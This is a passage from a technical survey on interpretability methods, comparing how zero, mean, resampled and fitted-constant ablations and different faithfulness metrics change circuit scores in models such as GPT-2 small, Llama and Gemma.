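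*Weight Patching* (2026) found closer agreement between measures when it ranked the heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B on a task about capital cities. The top 20 heads and top 200 neurons were largely the same whether ranked by KL divergence or by a measure of similarity between internal vectors. This is reassuring for that task, but one task in one model can't show that the choice of measure is generally harmless. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work on the task with John and Mary in which different combinations of corruption method and measure found different subsets of the known heads, and none found them all.

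### Averaging over prompts

The simplest way to combine prompts is to average the raw probability differences. No division is involved, so no single prompt can push the result outside −1 to 1. But the average depends on the mix of prompts. It is 17 percentage points over the three starting points in the two-token example. With more prompts near even odds it would be higher, although the component's effect would still be 2 logits on each prompt. Increases and decreases can also cancel out, so a component with large effects can have an average near zero.

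For ratios, such as the share of the intact model's logit difference that a kept set preserves, the result depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on three prompts are 4, 5 and 0.1, and the kept set's are 3.6, 4.5 and −0.3. The separate ratios are 0.9, 0.9 and −3, which average −0.4. Dividing the kept set's average logit difference by the intact model's gives 0.86. Averaging the ratios makes the kept set look like a complete failure because of a shift of 0.4 logits on the third prompt, where the intact model's logit difference was close to zero.

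Wu and colleagues met this problem when scoring circuits for verb agreement in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. On one prompt, a circuit of 31 connections had a ratio 0.27 away from the ideal value of 1, while a larger circuit's ratio was about 80 away. Extreme scores usually occurred on prompts where the intact model's own effect was close to zero. The raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts, so the circuits were not failing badly there. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend summing the numerators and denominators separately across prompts before dividing. This also matches most ranking methods, which average a component's scores over prompts.

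Dividing averages doesn't help if the intact model barely shows the behaviour on any prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues computed normalised scores for the years task in Pythia-160M, and these went outside the range from 0 to 1 for every ranking method, with some values above 1.5 or below −0.5. Random rankings gave similarly unstable scores. They attribute the instability to the small gap between the intact model and the floor. The same task gave stable scores in GPT-2 small, where the gap is larger. When the gap is as small as in Pythia-160M, the raw differences are more informative than a normalised score.

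A ratio of averages also gives most of the weight to prompts on which the model has a strong preference, and can hide failures on the rest. Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested a published circuit of 26 heads on the task with John and Mary, replacing the removed activations with averages. The circuit's faithfulness score, based on the mean logit difference, was 0.956. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. The model's errors are rare (225 of 26,000 prompts in one of their test sets), so they barely affect the mean.

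The gap may arise because models make errors when two answers are nearly tied, so any small disturbance could change the choice. Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins. The gap persisted on this task for every circuit and ablation method they tried, though it shrank in several other settings. The circuit seems to explain how the model finds the right name, but not why it sometimes chooses the wrong one.

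### What to report beside the difference

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) count the measure among the choices left to researchers when they score a circuit. If a write-up reports only one measure, readers can't tell whether another would have given a different answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several, which takes little extra work because they all come from the same runs of the model. A result that holds across several measures is stronger evidence than a result from one.

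For a removal or keep-only test, the most useful additions are the following:

- the target's probability before and after the ablation, as well as the difference
- the logit difference with a named rival, and the log-probability of each answer
- the share of prompts on which the top token changes, with prompts the model got right and wrong counted separately
- the spread of the effect over prompts, or a confidence interval for its average
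- the same figures for the matched random control

If a report can add only one thing to the probability difference, it should add the probabilities before and after ablation. From 0.999 and 0.904, a reader can work out that the lead of "mirror" shrank by between 4 and 6 logits. The difference of 0.095 alone would also fit a fall from 0.50 to 0.405, a change of less than 0.4 in log-odds.

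## Why zero is not a neutral value

As Oskin points out, the transformer architecture does not define any particular value as "no output". Zero seems the obvious replacement for a removed activation because a component that outputs zero adds nothing to the residual stream. But many components add much the same thing on every input, and the later layers were trained with that contribution always present. Zeroing such a component removes this constant contribution as well as what the component computed about the current prompt.

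### The average and the part that varies

A component's output on an input x can be written as

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

where μ is its average output over some stated set of inputs and δ(x) is the amount by which this input's output differs from that average. Zero-ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation writes μ in place of the output, so it removes only δ(x).

Suppose a model's logit for the target token is 4.0 higher than its logit for the only rival token. One head contributes 3.2 of this difference, the sum of μ = 3.0 and δ = 0.2.

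| Run | Logit difference | Target's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4.0 | 0.982 |
| Head mean-ablated | 3.8 | 0.978 |
| Head zeroed | 0.8 | 0.690 |

These figures hold every other component fixed, so they leave out any self-repair.

The head would seem important to a researcher who only zeroed it and nearly irrelevant to one who only mean-ablated it. Both measurements are correct. The model's level of confidence depends on the head's output, but very little on how the head responds to this particular prompt, because a constant output of 3.0 would produce almost the same confidence.

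μ is not always irrelevant to the behaviour, however. If the researcher averages over ordinary text, μ is what the head adds whatever the subject. If every prompt in the set asks for a capital city, μ may include a signal that a capital city should come next. Mean ablation leaves that signal in place, while zero-ablation removes it.

The two methods can even give a head's effect opposite signs. If δ were −1.0 instead of 0.2, the head would contribute 2.0 logits in total. Zeroing it would cut the lead from 4.0 to 2.0, suggesting that the head promotes the target, while mean ablation would raise the lead to 5.0, suggesting the opposite.

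### A head that mattered only when zeroed

A small experiment from 2026 found a disagreement of this kind in Gemma-2-2B. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12 and chose a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. To find which head activated it, they ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 artificial prompts containing a repetition and recorded how much the feature's activation changed.

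| Head | Change when zeroed | Change when mean-ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Head 3 looked like the source of the feature under zero-ablation, but no head lowered the feature when mean-ablated. Ablating head 6, however, lowered a different feature by about 30% with either method.

This experiment covers one feature in one layer of one model. The qualitative result held for three separately trained autoencoders, but the percentages come from a single run. Mean ablation also doesn't establish that no head drives this feature. The averages came from the same repetition prompts, so if head 3 contributes similarly on all of them, its average may preserve that contribution. The experiment is good evidence that zero-ablation alone is not enough to support a claim about what a head drives, but it provides little evidence about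 how often the two methods disagree this badly.

### When the average is enormous

The clearest evidence that a constant can be indispensable comes from individual entries of the residual stream. These are not components in the usual sense, but they also divide into a constant part μ and an input-dependent part δ. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few entries are thousands of times larger than the rest and hardly vary with the input. The largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while a typical entry had a magnitude of about 0.2.

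Zeroing up to four of these entries in the layer where they first appear raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%. Setting the same entries to their averages left perplexity at 5.47 and barely changed accuracy. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries did no harm. Almost all the damage therefore came from removing the average, μ. The model needed these entries even though they carried almost no information about the text.

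Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models. These are some of their perplexities on the same kind of text:

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

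A large μ is therefore a reason to doubt that zero is neutral, but it doesn't guarantee that zeroing will damage the model. The effect depends on how the later layers respond to the missing constant, and Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would be damaged.

### How often zero and the mean agree

For many components, the choice between zero and mean ablation makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference within the variation between test samples. On arithmetic, it fell by 60.2 and 55.4 points. Restoring μ recovered little performance, so most of what these heads contributed to the task must have been in δ.

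Oskin likewise found that replacing the top contributors to a prediction with zeros, means or values from another input changed the answer about equally often, to within seven percentage points. Oskin's explanation is that a large contribution is lost whichever value replaces it. This can only be true where the contribution is mostly δ, because mean ablation preserves μ.

The two methods should agree when μ is close to zero, and Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they ablated the 1% of residual-stream entries that responded most to it and compared the loss of accuracy under each method. In five models with averages of around 0.0001 or less, the losses correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2 XL, where the averages were often well away from zero, the correlation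 was only 0.541.

The high correlations are nearly guaranteed, since replacing a value with 0.0001 is almost the same as replacing it with 0. The low correlation is harder to interpret. A mean is a gentler replacement than zero only if it is the component's own mean, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe theirs as an average over all entries in all layers, which may be far from the usual value of any particular entry. On randomly chosen entries, their mean ablation also reduced accuracy by 5.8%, compared with 1.7% for zeros.

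### States the network never meets

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose that overwriting an activation with a constant harms the model in two ways. It removes the information the activation carried, and it pushes the model's internal state off-distribution, away from the states that occur in normal use. They expect the second harm to grow with the distance between the constant and the component's usual value. Li and Janson make a similar distinction in their analysis of ablation error.

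Zero-ablation can mislead when zero lies outside a component's normal range. Suppose a component's activation a always lies between 2.8 and 3.2, and a later neuron computes max(0, 2 − a). On real inputs 2 − a is always negative, so the neuron never fires. Setting a to zero makes the neuron output 2. If that output raises a rival token's logit, the target token's probability falls. A researcher who treats the ablation as simple removal would count this fall as evidence that the component supports the target, even though it came from a neuron that has no effect on ordinary predictions.

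Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such a route a hidden pathway. Their example uses averages instead of zeros. They built a small circuit that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B, and shifted the internal states of B inputs by the average difference between the classes. The circuit then classified them as A, as intended, but for one of the two B inputs it did so entirely through a unit that no natural input of either class activates.

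So averages and values from real inputs are not automatically safe either. Grant and colleagues give a geometric argument. Suppose a pair of activations always falls within a circle of radius r around some centre. Measured from that centre, one input may give (r, 0) and another (0, r). Combining the first activation from one with the second from the other gives (r, r), a pair that never occurs because it is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each value is normal by itself.

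Moving a state off-distribution does not affect the output if the later weights are insensitive to the direction of the move. Grant and colleagues had no general method for telling these harmless shifts from harmful ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes up this problem and notes that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

### What a score means off-distribution

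The same worry arose earlier in work on input words. Hooker and others objected that when a model does worse on an input with parts removed, either the missing information or the strangeness of the altered input could be the cause. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection is too weak. They argue that the cause of the drop is not in doubt for one trained model, because the researcher replaced the words and the prediction changed.

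Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data. But a model has learned nothing about inputs unlike any in that data, so its response to them depends heavily on things like its random starting weights and training settings. Their example is a model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To score a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a special mask token and sees how the prediction changes. The model never saw the mask token during this training, so its prediction for that token is largely arbitrary, and every importance score is measured against that prediction.

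They also tested how much the choice of replacement matters by training BERT and RoBERTa (a similar model) on two classification tasks, with ten random seeds each, and removing randomly chosen words in five ways. Because the words were the same each time, any difference in accuracy came from the method of removal. With BERT on film-review sentences, replacing words with vectors of zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 percentage points lower than replacing them with the mask token.

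Training models on examples with words already removed eliminated most of the differences between methods. Comprehensiveness scores also fell, in one comparison by 24 points. Some of the large drops in probability that researchers had read as evidence of importance therefore depended on the altered inputs being unfamiliar to the model.

The argument also applies to internal activations, but less neatly. A mask token may be new to a classifier, whereas many neurons are at zero most of the time. Training on ablated examples is also a poor remedy, because it would produce a different network from the one under study. The distinction between an effect and its interpretation still applies. A drop after zeroing shows what this network does in that state, but the further the state is from normal, the less we can infer from the drop about how the network ordinarily works.

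### Removing one component rescales the rest

Zeroing can also change the logits through the final normalisation layer, which divides the residual stream by its own size. Leaving out the centring step that some models include, the logit of token t is

$$z_t = \frac{U_t \cdot (\gamma \odot h)}{\rho}$$

where h is the final residual vector, ρ is its size, U_t is the token's unembedding vector and γ is a set of learned weights. Removing a component usually makes h shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains. (The exception is a component that was mostly cancelling others, whose removal makes h longer.)

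Suppose h has length 10, and the removed component supplied a vector of length 6 at right angles to the rest. What remains has length 8. Even if the component contributed nothing directly to any logit, removing it multiplies them all by 10/8, or 1.25. A lead of 4.0 over a single rival becomes 5.0, and the target's probability rises from 0.982 to 0.993. The component therefore appears to have suppressed the target, although it only affected the scale of the logits.

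Oskin describes this effect as a shift of the whole vocabulary. Dividing by a smaller number is a rescaling, however, and softmax treats the two differently. Adding the same constant d to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, while multiplying every logit by s changes them:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + d}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + d}} = p_i \qquad\qquad \frac{e^{s z_i}}{\sum_j e^{s z_j}} = \frac{p_i^{\,s}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,s}}$$

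The distribution becomes flatter when s is below 1 and sharper when s is above 1, so that likely tokens gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones. If a component writes in a direction that all the unembedding vectors share, removing it instead shifts every logit by about the same amount.

Either effect makes the fall in the target's logit a poor measure of damage. Oskin removed increasing numbers of top components, compared this fall with the change in margin, and counted how often one measure indicated that the removal had helped the target while the other indicated that it had hurt it.

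| Model | Typical target logit | Disagreement, median | Disagreement, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −77.8 | 39% | 45% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 5.3 | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 23.6 | 5% | 17% |
| GPT-2-style model | 12.3 | 3% | 17% |

GPT-2's logits are far below zero, so rescaling them can produce the disagreement. If the target's logit is −77.8 and a rival's is −80.8, multiplying both by 1.1 gives −85.6 and −88.9. The target's logit falls by 7.8, which looks like serious damage, but its lead grows from 3.0 to 3.3. Rescaling is a less likely explanation for OLMo-2, whose target logits are closer to zero, so shifts common to both logits may be responsible there.

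The margin is a better measure than the raw logit because a shift common to both logits cancels out. Rescaling still multiplies the margin by s. The sign of the margin still shows correctly which token is ahead, but its size reflects both the loss of the component and the change of scale. A researcher can separate the two effects by recomputing the logits with ρ held at its value from the intact run.

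Normalisation has similar effects inside the network, since most current models also normalise the stream before each attention layer and MLP block. OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 normalise each block's output before adding it to the stream, so in these models zeroing one head also rescales the output of the other heads in its layer. Mean ablation usually disturbs the scale less, because μ still contributes to the size of the stream.

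### Where zero is a sensible choice

Zero is easiest to defend for components that are normally off. Suppose a sparse-autoencoder feature is active on 1% of inputs and its activation on those inputs averages 5. Its average over all inputs is then 0.05. On an input where the feature is at 5, zero-ablation removes 5 and mean ablation removes 4.95, so the results will be nearly identical. The feature is also at zero on most inputs, while it may never be at 0.05.

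Many MLP neurons have an activation at or near zero when they are inactive. With the activation function ReLU, a neuron's activation is exactly zero whenever its input is negative. With GELU, which GPT-2 uses, an inactive neuron's activation is close to zero. Zero is less clearly the inactive value in the gated MLP blocks of many recent models, where a neuron's activation is the product of two terms and can have either sign. In Llama-3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, Oskin found that nearly half the components carrying a prediction had negative activations. For such neurons, zero is in the middle of the range instead of at its lower end, so it is worth checking how often the activation is near zero.

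Oskin edited attention channels to respond to a chosen token in models with different activation functions. In the GPT-2-style model, the edited channel gathered 0.38 where the token was present and −0.06 where it was absent, so its resting value was close to zero. In a version that passes these values through a sigmoid function, which gives ½ for an input of zero, the figures were 0.524 and 0.485. Zeroing that channel would remove about 0.5 everywhere, which is mostly its resting value, since the token accounted for only 0.04.

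Zero is a normal value for a component that is usually off, but this justifies zeroing only a few such components at a time. A keep-only test zeroes so many at once that it can take the model far off-distribution, even though each zero is normal on its own. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models adapted to low-resource languages, reports that with zero-ablation, keep-only scores for attention heads varied more than removal results.

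Zero is also the right value for testing how a network behaves with a part deleted. When Michel and colleagues asked how many heads a translation model could lose, the relevant comparison was with a smaller model that didn't have those heads. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) trained a mask to find connections in GPT-2 small whose removal would make it produce less toxic text. Zeroing 12 of its 11,611 connections cut the average toxicity score from 0.944 to 0.567 on the prompts that had provoked the worst output, and barely affected its predictions of ordinary text. For this purpose it doesn't matter whether the zeros removed information or a constant, because the goal is the altered model itself.

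Checking whether zero is neutral matters most for attention heads. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it can't produce a zero output by attending to nothing. Sun and colleagues found that models direct much of their attention to a few tokens, often the first in the text, and that these tokens add nearly the same vector at every position. A head that attends to them in this way has a substantial μ even when nothing in the text is relevant to its function.

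Heads don't necessarily have large averages. Pochinkov and colleagues found that most individual entries in the vectors that heads produce were centred on zero. When they ablated a random half of these entries in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 48.0% with zeros and to 49.7% with averages. But a random half consists mostly of entries centred on zero, so the result is weak evidence about any particular head with a large average.

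When Park and colleagues zeroed the trivia heads in their smaller reasoning model, its score fell to zero on AIME'24, two other mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. The heads may do something that all four tests require, or the model may have lost a constant that its later layers depend on. Park and colleagues ablated only with zeros, and repeating the test with each head's output set to its own average would help to tell these explanations apart.

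## Replacing with means, resampled values or fitted constants

Instead of setting a component's activation to zero, a researcher can replace it with its average, its value on another input, its value on a specially written partner prompt, or a constant fitted to harm the model's performance as little as possible. These replacements remove different parts of what the component contributes, so a circuit that passes a test with one replacement can fail it with another.

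### Four procedures

Mean ablation replaces the component's activation on every test prompt with its average activation in the intact model over a reference set of inputs. The choice of reference inputs matters because the average retains whatever they have in common. Many researchers average over corrupted prompts, which keep the task's wording but lack the information needed for the answer.

The researcher also has to decide whether to average each token position separately. Activations at the first token are often very different from the rest, so a single average over all positions may not be typical of any position. Separate averages avoid this, but they work best when each position plays the same role in every prompt. Li and Subramani's prompts varied in length, so they averaged each position over the corrupted prompts long enough to include it. For positions beyond the end of the longest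 corrupted prompt, they used the average over all positions.

In resample ablation, the researcher runs the intact model on another randomly chosen input and copies the component's activation from that run. When the researcher ablates several components, their values can all come from the same input or each from a different one.

Counterfactual ablation uses a partner prompt that differs from the original only in the detail under study, rather than a random input. For "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the usual partner has a first year ending in 01, which makes almost any two-digit ending acceptable. The two prompts should line up token by token. Someone has to devise a suitable change for each new task, and for broad behaviours there may not be one.

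Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the fitted constant. They look for the single value that, when written into the component on every prompt, keeps the model's output as close as possible to normal:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[L\left(M_{c}(x),\, M(x)\right)\right]$$

Here M(x) is the intact model's output on prompt x, M_c(x) is its output with the component held at c, and L measures how much the two outputs differ. No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

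### Deleting information and inserting it

Li and Janson argue that an ablation can harm a model in two ways. Deletion is the loss of the information the activation carried about the current prompt. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement value, which later components process as if it were genuine. This value may lead them to respond as they would to a different prompt, or it may conflict with the activations of the untouched components and put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the model needed the component's information.

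A simple case shows how much spoofing can add. Suppose a component's activation is μ + δ(x), its average plus a part that varies with the prompt, and the model's output is this activation plus other terms that stay fixed. Let σ² be the variance of δ, and measure damage as the average squared change in the output. Then the damage from each replacement is

$$\text{zero: } \mu^2 + \sigma^2 \qquad \text{mean: } \sigma^2 \qquad \text{resample: } 2\sigma^2$$

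None of the three replacements depends on the current prompt, so they all delete the same information. Zero-ablation adds μ² to the damage because it also removes the constant, and resampling adds σ² because it introduces another prompt's variation. With μ = 3 and σ = 1, the damage is 10 for zero, 1 for the mean and 2 for resampling.

In this example the mean is also the best possible constant, but it isn't always. Suppose a component outputs −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones. If both are equally common, its mean is 0, a value it never produces, and later components may respond to it unpredictably. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest using the component's most common value instead, which they call peak ablation. In their test on Mistral 7B, peak ablation gave an accuracy of 51.3%, slightly better than using means or zeros.

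Optimal ablation does at least as well as any replacement that ignores the prompt. If g(c) is the average loss with the component held at c, then drawing the replacement at random gives an average of g over the values drawn, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond that minimum is spoofing, since the fitted constant avoids it without telling the model anything more about the prompt. (Counterfactual ablation falls outside this argument because the partner prompt depends on the original.)

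### How much of the damage is spoofing

Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. For the median component, the table shows the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each of the other methods. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matched the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
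|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled value | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual value | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

According to Li and Janson, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from inserting the zero, not from losing the component's information. Zero-ablation, resampling and mean-ablation fall in the same order as in the worked example. Zero-ablation also gave the ranking of components least like the counterfactual ranking, which matters when choosing components by their measured effect.

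Whether the excess counts as an error depends on what the researcher wants to know. If a head always adds a signal that a name should come next, Li and Janson count the loss of that signal as spoofing, because the signal carries no information about which prompt the model is reading. A researcher studying how the model determines that a name should come next would count the signal as part of the head's function.

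Li and Janson also used fitted constants in keep-only tests, where they kept some of the connections between components and ablated the rest. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under fitted constants had 32% lower loss than the best one under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. They conclude that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than earlier tests suggested.

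A comparison with a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand supports this. With fitted constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the handmade one. With each of the other replacements, an automatic search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the handmade one. If the handmade circuit is roughly right, the best alternative should not have far lower loss under a good test, and only fitted constants met this condition.

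The constants could also be narrowing the gap by compensating for what is missing from a circuit. GPT-2 small has more than 150 heads and MLP blocks, and each needs its own vector of constants, so the fit adjusts many thousands of numbers. Because the constants are the same on every prompt, they cannot indicate whether a particular prompt calls for "John" or "Mary", but they can supply everything the task's prompts have in common. Fitting the constants with every connection removed would show how much of a circuit's score they can produce alone.

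### The case for resampling

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with a value the component has actually produced, so a component that outputs −1 or +1 will get one of those values and never 0. Resampling also keeps vectors at a realistic length. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a vector shorter than a typical one, which can disturb the normalisation layers.

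Resampling can also test a specific claim about what a component computes. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, starts from the idea that an explanation of a network implies which activations can be swapped without changing its behaviour. The method makes those swaps and checks whether the behaviour changes.

Redwood Research studied a model that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. Suppose a researcher thinks that one head matters only because it detects whether there are as many closing brackets as opening ones. If so, replacing its output on one sequence with its output on another should not hurt performance, as long as the counts match in both sequences or in neither. The researcher makes such replacements and measures performance. A large drop means that the head was supplying information other than whether the counts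 match.

Ordinary resample ablation is the special case of causal scrubbing in which the hypothesis is that the component doesn't matter, so a value from any input should work. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than keeping or removing whole components because it requires researchers to specify what a head does, and they could otherwise keep the head in a circuit without knowing.

A pass is still weak evidence if the explanation is vague. If every component may depend on every detail of the input, no real swaps are possible, so the explanation can't fail. The full method also takes a lot of compute. Miller and colleagues point out that it treats each path through the network separately, and that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

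### Where resampling misleads

The result from a single draw is noisy because it depends on which input supplied the value. Averaging over many draws gives a stable estimate, but it doesn't remove the extra σ² in the worked example, because that term is already an average over draws.

Drawing a separate input for each component can combine values that never occur together, a problem that Grant and colleagues illustrated with a circle. For example, two heads that normally represent the same person as the giver of the present may receive values from prompts about different people. Taking both values from the same prompt prevents this mismatch, but they can still conflict with the values of components that the researcher left running on the original prompt.

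A value from another prompt can also favour that prompt's answer. Suppose the target leads its only rival by 3 logits, and one head contributes 2 of these. On a partner prompt where the rival is correct, the head contributes −2 logits to the same lead.

| Run | Target's lead | Target's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 0.95 |
| Head's contribution removed | 1 | 0.73 |
| Head's value taken from the partner | −1 | 0.27 |

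The value from the partner prompt doubles the apparent effect in logits and reverses the model's answer. This happened in Pythia 2.8B with a circuit that identifies which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing the circuit's activations with means left accuracy at chance (33%), while resampling lowered it to 0% because the new values favoured a different sport. A neutral partner prompt avoids most of this influence. For the task with John and Mary, researchers often use a prompt with three unrelated names, so that none of them is the right answer.

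Finally, resampling cannot detect information that both inputs share. Miller and colleagues show this in a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One head uses a connection only to get the position of each token, which is the same in every input. Resampling therefore replaces this information with an identical copy and makes the connection appear unnecessary, whereas zeroing the connection removes the information and makes it appear necessary.

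The two results led to a mistaken verdict on automatic methods for finding circuits. Conmy and others had tested three such methods on this model and another like it. The methods searched by resampling, but the list of correct connections came from zero-ablation, and none recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues repeated the comparison with a list based on resampling and adjusted two of the methods to ablate individual connections. All three then recovered the new list perfectly.

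### Removal agrees, keep-only does not

Oskin ran both tests on the GPT-2-style model, using the same components with three different replacements. The table shows how often the prediction changed in the removal test and how often it stayed the same in the keep-only test.

| Test | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top components replaced, prediction changed | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| All other components replaced, prediction preserved | 33% | 5% | 3% |

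This set appears to account for a third of the predictions when the replacement values are zeros, but almost none when they are resampled. The removal results barely differ between the two methods.

Oskin's explanation for the keep-only result is that zero-ablation also removes the contributions that lower the predicted token's logit. In this model, those contributions add up to about twenty times the net contribution. Removing all of them can leave the token's logit higher than in the intact model.

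Zeroing also deletes the thousands of components that push for the answer, so the loss of opposition can't be the full explanation. Suppose the net contribution is 10. The kept components supply 9, and the others supply +201 and −200, which nearly cancel. Zeroing the others leaves 9. Replacing them with means or with values from another input keeps them all active, but there is no reason for them to cancel on this prompt. If the positive part falls by only 3%, to 195, the total drops to 4. The new values may also add to the logits of rival tokens, whereas zeros add nothing.

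Passing the test with zeros shows that the kept components can produce the prediction when the others contribute nothing. To pass with resampled values, they must produce it while thousands of other components are responding to a different text. This is a severe test, and failing it does not show that the kept components play no part in the prediction.

Oskin then tried a more realistic background, fitting one matrix per layer to predict the residual stream after the layer from the stream before it. The matrix stands in for the routine work that the layer does regardless of the text. When a matrix replaced a single layer, the model still gave the same token on a median of 92% of predictions. Oskin then searched for small sufficient sets of components, using either the matrices or zeros as the background. The median set had 18 components with the matrices and 16 with zeros.

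So small sufficient sets don't arise only because the rest of the model is zeroed. The 33, 5 and 3 percent figures still stand, though, because they describe one fixed set under three replacements, whereas the search could select different components for each background. The matrices also disrupt the model less than a mean or a random draw does, because they act on the current prompt's residual stream and so preserve some information about that prompt. By themselves, they produced the model's token on a quarter of predictions, which Oskin excluded from the comparison.

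### When zero is the harsher choice

Zeros can also make a keep-only test harder. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, found this when they cut GPT-2 small down to the parts it needs for a single task. They worked backwards from the last layer and ablated one component at a time. If the output's KL divergence from the original model rose by less than a set threshold, they permanently deleted the component. Under mean ablation, a deleted component's average remained in the model as a constant.

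At the same threshold, models pruned with zeros were generally larger than those pruned with means. On a task that required the last letter of a three-letter acronym, pruning with zeros could shrink the model by about 20% before accuracy collapsed. Pruning with means produced a model that was 33% smaller and still had 100% accuracy, with only two attention heads and all its MLP blocks. García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute the difference to zeros pushing later components off-distribution, which makes more components appear important.

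Their reference prompts probably contributed to the difference. Averages over acronym prompts can retain the information that a capital letter should come next, so the constants themselves help produce the prediction. Oskin's predictions came from varied text, where an average contains little information about the next word. The two studies also differ in the size of their components, and García-Carrasco and colleagues repeated their search for each replacement instead of keeping one set fixed. Zero is therefore not reliably an easier or harder replacement than the others, and a researcher has to run a second replacement to find out which it is for a particular circuit.

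### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues show how much the details of the ablation can change the score of the best-known circuit, the 26 heads in GPT-2 small for the task with John and Mary. Wang and others had reported that this circuit preserves 87% of the intact model's logit difference when they replaced the other heads with averages, taken separately at each position over prompts with three unrelated names.

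Resampling from the same prompts instead of averaging lowered the score, as did ablating at every position instead of letting each head in the circuit run only where it was supposed to matter. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. That result is awkward because the proposed circuit is a set of connections, so ablating connections tests it most closely.

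Scores were higher when the average was taken over a larger reference set of prompts. An average over a few prompts probably still contains traces of the particular names in them, which pull the model towards wrong answers. Scores also varied greatly from prompt to prompt and were higher when the sentence named the recipient second.

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two made all the same choices. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the replacement, the reference prompts and the positions all match.

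Removal tests can be much more stable. Li and Subramani repeated their removal experiments with averages over the corrupted prompts of the task they were scoring. These are the results for necessity and for the specificity gap, which measures how much more damage a task suffers from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's:

| Components and ranking | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
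|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The gaps are in percentage points. In both columns, neurons are specific to a task, while heads and blocks mostly aren't. The accuracy losses under the two replacements correlated at 0.97 for heads and blocks, and at 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons. Some individual results changed more. For example, the necessity of the neurons that RelP selected fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in one Llama model and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other.

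This agreement and Oskin's both come from removing whole sets of highly ranked components. Li and Janson ablated every component individually, including many with weak effects, and found that replacing with zeros and replacing with counterfactual values gave quite different rankings. So the choice of replacement probably matters less for testing a set of strong components than for deciding which components belong in it.

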